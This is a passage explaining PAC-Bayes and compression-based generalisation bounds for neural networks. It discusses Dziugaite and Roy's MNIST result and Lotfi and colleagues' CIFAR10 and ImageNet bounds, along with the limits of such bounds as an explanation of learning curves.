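Another response is to give up on rates and compute a bound for a particular network after training. Dziugaite and Roy did this in 2017 with a PAC-Bayes bound, which applies to a classifier with random weights. Before looking at the data, one fixes a probability distribution P over weights. After training, one chooses a second distribution Q, concentrated around the trained weights, and draws new weights from Q for each prediction. With probability at least 1 − δ, the training error a and the true error b of this randomised classifier satisfy

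a·log(a/b) + (1 − a)·log((1 − a)/(1 − b)) ≤ (KL(Q, P) + log(2√n/δ))/n.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q, P) measures how far training has moved Q from P, and it replaces the number of weights in the bound. If the network performs well even when its weights are quite imprecise, Q can be broad and the divergence small.

Dziugaite and Roy trained a network with one hidden layer of 600 units to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9 on 55,000 MNIST images. It had about 470,000 weights, more than eight per image, so a bound based on counting weights would be uninformative. The divergence was only about 5,100. Dividing by n gives 0.093, and with a training error of 2.8% the inequality limits the true error to about 16%. The randomised network's test error was 3.4%. When they trained a network of the same size on random labels, which cannot be predicted, the bound exceeded 100%.

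Harder images give much weaker results. In 2022 Sanae Lotfi and colleagues compressed trained networks and bounded the error using the length of the compressed description instead of the number of weights. The bound was about 58% for CIFAR10 and just over 93% for ImageNet, where guessing among the thousand classes has an error of 99.9%. Choosing P using part of the training data lowered the bounds to about 17% and 41%. But P may then already describe a good classifier, and the remaining data act much like a test set. Lotfi and colleagues therefore argued that bounds with a P chosen in advance better explain why networks generalise.

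Even the MNIST bound is less useful as a guarantee than a test set. Ten thousand fresh test images would limit the same randomised classifier's error to under 5% with 95% confidence. The bound is interesting because it shows that a network with far more weights than examples can have a small effective complexity. It does not explain a learning curve, because it holds at one sample size. When the training error is close to zero, the bound is roughly KL(Q, P)/n. For the bound to explain the ResNet's exponent of 0.56 on CIFAR10, the divergence would have to grow only as n^0.44, and a theory would have to derive that growth from some property of photographs.
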